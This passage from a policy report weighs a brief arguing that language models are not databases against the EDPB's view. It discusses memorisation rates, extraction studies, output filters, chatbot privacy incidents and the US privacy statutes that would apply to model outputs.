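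### The dispute over the database analogy

In February 2026, the International Center for Law and Economics, a US research organisation, published the brief *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026). It argues that regulators too often treat a language model as if it held records that someone could look up. Stout contends that a model's weights encode probabilities, that memorisation is rare, and that safeguards such as deduplication and output filters reduce it further. The brief therefore concludes that the law should deal with what a model discloses and how people use it, rather than with the weights.

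The EDPB says in its opinion that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate, only parameters that represent probabilities. It does not describe them as databases, so it and Stout largely agree on the technical description. They disagree about when the law should intervene. The EDPB considers a realistic possibility of extraction enough, while Stout would wait until a model's output reveals something about an identifiable person or a company breaks a specific duty.

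Stout's evidence that memorisation is rare has weaknesses. The brief cites a rate of about 0.1% from the GPT-2 extraction study, but that rate is calculated as if none of the outputs the researchers left uninspected contained memorised text. Stout also states that chat models produce memorised text at rates well below 1%, even under attack, but the rate in the main attack on GPT-3.5 was about 3% of tokens.

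According to the brief, recent leading models continue about 1% to 4% of test passages word for word. GPT-3.5 scored in the same range on passages it had already written out during the attack, so a low score is weak evidence that a model has memorised little. Stout acknowledges that these tests use ordinary text and do not measure how easily someone could obtain sensitive personal data.

A low disclosure rate can also affect many people. One collection of training text contained 70.2 million phone numbers. The rate measured for email addresses that occurred only once in the Enron archive was 0.2%. At that rate, a model could disclose about 140,000 of the phone numbers. This is an illustration and not an estimate, because the 70.2 million include business numbers and repeats, and the rate for phone numbers may differ from the rate for email addresses.

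The brief offers even less evidence on filters. It cites the developers' technical reports on Llama 3 and Gemma 3 but gives no figure for how many leaks a filter stops. It also states that no technique eliminates leakage for every possible prompt.

Stout argues more convincingly that memorisation is an imperfect measure of harm to privacy. Personal data in an answer may come from a search, an uploaded document or a guess, as in several of the incidents above. A regulator who looked only at Grok's weights would have missed the addresses that came from a data broker. Stout also expects private individuals to be at less risk than academics, journalists and others whose details appear all over the web. The experiments on repetition support this, but the calls to Fernando show that a person with little visible online presence can still be affected.

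The two approaches differ more sharply on false statements. Stout argues that an invented claim about someone is not a leak, and that treating it as one would push developers to suppress useful abilities. The brief compares the harm to defamation when a chatbot mixes facts with false claims, as in Holmen's case. The EDPB's opinion covers accurate and inaccurate personal data that someone might extract from a model, and the GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate. Holmen could therefore complain under EU law without proving that the model had memorised anything.

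An approach based on outputs also needs laws that cover those outputs. Stout reviews five US federal privacy statutes and finds that each applies to particular businesses or services: health care, credit reporting, online services for children, finance and video. A general chatbot that repeats a home address from a data broker's page would probably fall outside all five, unless someone used the answer for a purpose such as deciding on a loan or a job. Harrison Dupré notes that the brokers' databases generally do not violate federal privacy law either. The people whose addresses Grok gave out would therefore have to rely on state law or on privacy torts, such as the public disclosure of private facts. A court might not consider an address private if a broker already sells it.
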